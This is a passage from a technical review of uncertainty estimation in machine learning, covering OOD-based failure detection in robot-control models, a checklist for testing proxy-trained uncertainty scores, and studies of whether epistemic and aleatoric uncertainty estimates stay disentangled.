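The last column is optimistic because, at each level of coverage, it uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test data. Some possible pair always amounts to using a single score, so two scores can never do worse than one in this column.

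In a separate test, the researchers chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as the OOD set. The F1 score, which balances the share of accepted predictions that are right against the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, was 0.244 with softmax confidence, 0.249 with an OOD score and 0.260 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 0.319 with both scores. Choosing thresholds on the wrong OOD set therefore lowered F1 by 0.059, much more than the 0.011 to 0.016 gained by adding a second score.

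### Where unfamiliarity and failure go together

Evidence from robotics is mixed. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) tested two novelty detectors on a robot-control model in 6,000 simulated runs with changes to object position, object appearance or surroundings. One detector measures the distance from the model's features to clusters of familiar features. The other trains a small network to copy a fixed random network's outputs on familiar features, then uses the copying error as the novelty score.

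Across 12 kinds of shift, the distance detector's AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.362 to 0.948, and the copying detector's from 0.542 to 0.968. Novelty is a poor predictor of failure when the robot often succeeds in surroundings that look new to it. The highest figure is also uncertain, because the robot failed in only about 11 of the 500 runs with that shift.

Lee and Har's method makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the planned movements differ across five versions of the model. It needs no extra training, and its average AUROC was 0.866, compared with 0.625 and 0.736 for the novelty detectors.

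The ranking changed on a real robot with a single task, putting a cup in a box. The model was trained with a green cup and tested with a black one. The copying detector did best, with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the weight-changing method. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked in such a narrow task. This is plausible, though the test had only 20 failures. Keller and colleagues found a similar link when they compared whole tasks.

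Unfamiliarity is therefore most useful as a warning when the model has no right answer to give, as with new classes, or when the task is so narrow that most departures from the training data cause errors. It is least useful for a model that generalises well, which gets many unfamiliar inputs right.

### Testing a proxy on one's own task

Because results vary so much between datasets, anyone who plans to use a proxy-trained score should test it on labelled examples from the intended application:

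1. **Collect real shifts.** Use examples from another hospital, a new camera or a later month, and keep them out of training. Include both inputs the model can still get right and inputs for which it has no right answer. Use some of the shifts to choose settings and thresholds, and others only for the final test.
2. **Hold back types of perturbation.** If the proxy labels use noise, blur and pasted objects, train on two of these and test on the third, then rotate. This is a useful first check but does not replace the real shifts, as the probes of Yao and colleagues showed.
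3. **Fix the coverage.** If experts can check 20% of the cases, compare the error rates on the 80% that each score would accept. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 inputs. If the proxy-trained score leaves 40 of them among the 800 accepted answers and softmax confidence leaves 32, the error rates are 5% and 4%, and softmax confidence is the better choice, even if the proxy-trained score is much better at OOD detection. Resampling the test inputs shows how easily chance could reverse such a small difference.
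4. **Score familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately.** In the example with the dogs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.75 for errors on the mixture, although it could not rank errors at all within either group. For regression, also calculate the rank correlation with the size of the error within each group.
5. **Use strong baselines.** These should include softmax confidence and, if affordable, a small ensemble. Rounding can make softmax confidence look worse than it is, because many high probabilities become exactly 1 and their order is lost. When Jaeger and colleagues switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for a vision transformer's errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 to 0.949.
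6. **Test the threshold as well as the ranking.** Lee and Har set each alarm threshold using 50 successful familiar runs, which limits false alarms to 5% of such runs. The guarantee does not apply to shifted runs. Averaged over the 12 shifts, the copying detector's balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone, was only 0.630, where guessing gives 0.5.
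7. **Check what the training did to the model.** Compare accuracy with and without the proxy labels, on both familiar and shifted data. A method that creates many obvious mistakes can have a high AUROC for errors because those mistakes are easy to find. The error rate at a fixed coverage counts the mistakes that remain, so it exposes this problem.

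## Whether the epistemic and aleatoric estimates stay separate

Many uncertainty methods estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately because the two call for different responses. A high epistemic estimate is a reason to collect more data, while a high aleatoric estimate is a reason to buy a better instrument or accept the error. The estimates can guide this choice only if they are disentangled, meaning that the epistemic one responds only to missing knowledge and the aleatoric one only to noise in the data. Most tests of this follow the convention that OOD inputs should raise only the epistemic estimate and noise only the aleatoric one.

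### What added noise stands for

Researchers disagree about whether added noise should represent epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues add noise to inputs to teach epistemic uncertainty, while *Var-JEPA* blends digits with static to teach aleatoric uncertainty. Evaluations differ in the same way. *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) treats noise on a vibration signal as aleatoric. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) treats random black and white pixels as a departure from the training data, which should raise the epistemic estimate.

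By definition, uncertainty is epistemic if training on more examples with the same noise would reduce it. Noise therefore creates both kinds of uncertainty for a model that hasn't been trained on it. In the earlier example, an error of 0.25 split into 0.20 and 0.05. For a model that has learned from many examples with that noise, the noise creates only aleatoric uncertainty.

New noise can also leave the aleatoric estimate too low. The model in that example was trained only on clean inputs with exact answers, so it learned to predict an aleatoric variance of 0, and nothing in its training would make it predict 0.20 for a noisy input. Adding noise only to the test data therefore tests for a response that the model had no chance to learn.

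Ancell and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They generated small grey pictures, half of them with a bright spot on a noisy background, and trained a Bayesian network to estimate the spot's brightness. When they raised the background noise in the program that generates the pictures, the aleatoric estimate rose and the epistemic one stayed roughly constant. When they turned random pixels of ordinary test pictures black or white, a kind of noise absent from training, the epistemic estimate rose with the number of pixels corrupted. The second test used only the epistemic estimate, so the aleatoric one may have risen too.

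However, training on noisy data does not guarantee that the two estimates stay separate. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) trained image classifiers on data held by ten clients, some of which had Gaussian noise on part of their images. Within each affected client, they measured how well each estimate distinguished noisy images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.67 for entropy, the aleatoric estimate, and 0.61 for mutual information, the epistemic estimate. On images of house numbers, it was 0.66 and 0.62.

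The epistemic estimate responded less to noise when noise was more common in training. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.65 when two clients had noise on a fifth of their images, and 0.55 when eight clients had noise on three fifths. But the aleatoric AUROC also fell, from 0.68 to 0.60. A second aleatoric estimate, a variance output trained together with the classifier, did much worse. Its AUROC was 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on house numbers, so on house numbers it usually gave noisy images a lower variance than clean ones.

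### Noisy pictures and noisy prompts

In some methods, noise raises the epistemic estimate almost by definition. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use a written description to find an object in a picture. Its estimator looks up similar cases in a labelled collection. The epistemic estimate is high if there are few close matches, and the aleatoric estimate is high if there are many matches but the model often got them wrong.

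Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the pictures, covered parts of them, put typing errors in the descriptions, or reworded them. All four changes raised the epistemic estimate, and they interpret this as a correct response to unfamiliar inputs. But any change that moves an input away from the stored cases reduces the weight of its matches. Each of three similarity checks gives a case a weight of exp(−10d), where d is its distance from the input, so the weight falls from 0.37 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.05 at 0.3. The estimator would respond similarly to a reworded description that is still clear and to a covered object that nobody could identify, although the uncertainty about the covered object is aleatoric.

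Its aleatoric estimate has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues say it mainly reveals systematic failures of the model. If the picture and description determine the answer, better training could remove these failures, so they are epistemic under the definitions used here.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) gave a transformer prompts with up to 32 example triples (x, y, z), where z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The transformer has to work out this hidden rule from the examples and apply it to a new pair (x, y). When they replaced some of the z values in the prompt with random numbers, both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose. The epistemic estimate rose more with one approximate Bayesian method than with the other, so part of the increase came from the method rather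 than the noise.

Qchohi and Rossi had expected mainly the epistemic estimate to rise, because wrong examples make the rule harder to infer. Under the usual convention, mainly the aleatoric estimate would rise. Either expectation can be defended, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the new pair alone, the examples are data, and uncertainty about a and b is epistemic because more examples would reduce it. If the input is the whole prompt, a prompt full of wrong examples may not determine the answer, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. The standard formulas follow the second view, since they measure disagreement between versions of the network's weights. This also explains why the aleatoric estimate fell as the researchers added clean examples to the prompt.

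### Outliers as questions without an answer

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, dispute the other half of the convention, that OOD inputs should raise only the epistemic estimate. They argue that the uncertainty about many outliers is aleatoric. People who know what a radio is would still have to choose at random if asked to label a picture of one as either "cat" or "dog", because neither answer is right. More data would not reduce this uncertainty, since a thousand more radios labelled this way would still give a 50:50 split.

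They turn this argument into a model of how people build datasets. S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If p_y(x) is the probability that one annotator chooses class y, then

P(all choose y | x) = p_y(x)^S

P(no agreement | x) = 1 − Σ p_y(x)^S

where the sum runs over all classes. The second probability is highest when every class is equally likely. With two classes and ten annotators, it is 0.998 if each annotator is split 50:50, 0.65 if each chooses one class with a probability of 0.9, and 0.10 if that probability is 0.99.

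The formula gives outlier exposure a Bayesian justification. Researchers had trained classifiers to spread probability evenly across classes on outliers because doing so worked, but the usual loss was not the likelihood of any observation, so Bayesian methods had no principled way to use it. In this model, each outlier is an image on which the annotators disagreed, and the classifier learns to assign high probability to that disagreement. An extra parameter adjusts for how common such images are in training.

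Wang and Aitchison tested a Bayesian network trained this way, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers was 0.973, compared with 0.933 for ordinary outlier exposure and 0.904 for a Bayesian network without outliers. With CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.897, 0.779 and 0.810. The gains are large, but every AUROC was computed from total entropy, so the test does not show which kind of uncertainty rose. It also does not separate the benefit of the new loss from that of averaging several networks trained on outliers.

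The argument is convincing for radios, but it covers only outliers that have no valid class. Annotators would agree on the label for a truck in thick fog, and a classifier's uncertainty about that image is epistemic, because training on more pictures of foggy trucks would reduce it. They would probably also agree to call a lynx a cat. Even the experiment's outlier set does not fit the argument well, since ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

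The curation model also treats every disagreement as a sign of an outlier. A blurred photo that could show a cat or a dog therefore counts the same as the radio, which again confuses ambiguous inputs with out-of-distribution ones. Real curation also differs from ten independent votes. For CIFAR-10, students left out doubtful images as instructed, and one of the dataset's creators then checked every label.

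Outlier exposure changes how the standard formulas divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If every member of an ensemble has learned to give ten classes equal probability on outliers, the total entropy for an outlier is 2.30 nats, and all of it counts as aleatoric because the members agree. The better the training works, the lower the ensemble's epistemic estimate on unfamiliar inputs. Prior networks avoid this by using flat Dirichlet targets, but the researcher then sets the size of the epistemic part.

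### Random labels during training

*Not Just How Much, But Where* tests the effect of noise more cleanly by adding it before training. It replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, then measured both estimates on clean test images. Its score is the percentage increase in the epistemic estimate divided by the percentage increase in the aleatoric one. If label noise raises the aleatoric estimate by 50% and the epistemic estimate by 5%, the score is 0.1. The paper treats 0 as perfect disentanglement, 1 as full entanglement and anything above 0.3 as a substantial problem.

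Bayesian networks trained from scratch scored below 0.05 at every noise level, on both CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing. When the researchers froze a pre-trained network and trained only a Bayesian output on top, the scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.74 to 1.97. The score of 1.97 was at 10% noise, where the epistemic estimate rose almost twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the aleatoric one.

This is a warning for anyone who adds an uncertainty output to a fixed model. The paper attributes the difference to the training method, but the two setups also used different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. The paper also suggests that training on top of frozen networks contributed to the strong entanglement in an earlier benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), which used the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates as one test of disentanglement.

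Noisier labels raise epistemic uncertainty as well as aleatoric uncertainty, but both tests assume that separate estimates should move independently. In the earlier straight-line model, doubling the noise variance doubles both kinds of uncertainty, so exact estimates score 1, or "full entanglement". *Not Just How Much, But Where* itself cites a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates must be somewhat correlated. A score near 0 may therefore mean that the epistemic estimate changes too little with noise.

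### Comparing the estimates with calculated values

Judging how strongly the two estimates should be related requires the correct values of both uncertainties. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) calculate these values for regression in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They keep the input columns of 13 real datasets but generate the outputs by drawing a random function from a known family and adding known noise. Because they know the family and the noise, they can calculate how plausible each function is given the training data.

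The aleatoric value is the variance of the noise. The epistemic value is the model's expected squared error over all the plausible functions f, without the noise:

epistemic value at x = Var_f[f(x)] + (E_f[f(x)] − ŷ(x))²

The first term measures how much the plausible functions differ at x, and the second measures how far the model's prediction ŷ(x) is from their average. Wizgall and colleagues call the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic values the posterior risk.

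Suppose the plausible functions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 6 at x = 7, in the gap. A model that predicts 5 has an epistemic value of 6, and a model that predicts 8 has a value of 6 + (8 − 5)² = 15. If the true curve passes through 8, the second model's regret is zero, but its epistemic value is still 15 because the data don't show where the curve passes. An ensemble whose members all predict 8 would give an epistemic estimate of zero.

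The benchmark combines the 13 datasets with three function families, four noise patterns and two levels of data coverage into 312 tasks. Because noise and coverage vary independently, a method cannot succeed by responding to only one. The researchers ran 17 methods on each task with ten random seeds. Average rank correlations with the correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimate and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimate.

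An evidential network and a version of Lahlou and colleagues' error predictor did worst. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, VLGP and SNGP-Het, did best. SNGP-Het applies its Gaussian process to the features of a network constrained to keep dissimilar inputs apart. Adding this constraint to four other methods that rely on a single network's features raised their epistemic correlations by about 0.10. A head on a fixed model cannot benefit from the constraint because the model's features are already set.

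Every method's epistemic estimate followed the variance of the plausible functions, the first term of the formula, more closely than the formula's full value. The methods were better at detecting missing data than their own bias.

The correct values were also related, with an average rank correlation of 0.42 between the variance of the plausible functions and the noise. The table compares some of the methods with this correlation. The last column uses the full epistemic value, which is more weakly related to the noise.

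| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the correct correlation, variance only | Excess, full epistemic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Boosted trees with an evidential output | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The boosted trees rank inputs identically by both estimates, so the second estimate adds nothing to the ranking. For the other methods, much of the correlation is legitimate, and Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested, at least when they compare with the variance alone. Mucsányi co-wrote both papers. Low entanglement does not make an estimate accurate, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the noise. The deep ensemble's estimates are less correlated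 than those of VLGP and SNGP-Het, but further from the correct values.

This is the best available test of disentanglement, but it covers only tabular regression. The correct values also depend on the family of functions, so a method has an advantage when its assumptions match that family. The 17 methods tested don't include noise contrastive priors, EpiOut or networks trained on outliers, so how well those would do is still unknown.

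### Testing with the perturbation that defined the label

When no calculated values are available, studies often label uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric according to the test they run. Jalayer and colleagues trained networks to recognise six conditions of a bearing, one healthy and five faulty, from short vibration recordings. To test "epistemic uncertainty", they left one condition out of training and checked whether the networks flagged it. To test "aleatoric uncertainty", they added noise to 20% of the validation and test recordings. Both tests used the entropy of the averaged prediction as the score, which measures total uncertainty.

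The best ensemble flagged 97.5% of recordings from the missing condition and 10.3% of those from familiar ones. In most cases, the two ensembles flagged 80% to 100% of recordings with strong noise. These results are useful for an engineer who wants an alarm, but they do not measure disentanglement, because a single number cannot show which kind of uncertainty raised it. The noise was also absent from training, so by the reasoning above at least some of the "aleatoric" uncertainty was epistemic.

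The researchers chose one of the study's two alarm thresholds circularly, using validation data that contained the same missing condition, or the same type and strength of noise, as the test data. For the best ensemble, this cut false alarms on familiar conditions from 10.3% to 1.8% but also lowered detection of the missing condition from 97.5% to 89.1%. A factory couldn't set the threshold this way because it would have no recordings of the unknown fault.

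The problem is worse when the perturbation also supplies the training labels. Suppose a network has two uncertainty outputs, one trained to be high on recordings from unfamiliar machines and the other on recordings with added noise. If a test uses more recordings of the same two kinds, both outputs may score perfectly and appear disentangled, even though the network has only learned to recognise two kinds of recording. Swapping the names "epistemic" and "aleatoric" before training would produce equally good scores.

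The choice of inputs can affect which method does best, even in an independent OOD test. Wizgall and colleagues trained their 17 methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to detect red ones. Most red wines are chemically far from the white ones, and the methods ranked much as they had in the main benchmark. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the two rankings largely stopped agreeing. A deep ensemble came first with an AUROC of 0.67, while SNGP-Het and VLGP scored 0.55 and 0.53. The red wines were still recognisable, since a classifier trained to tell the two apart reached 0.95.
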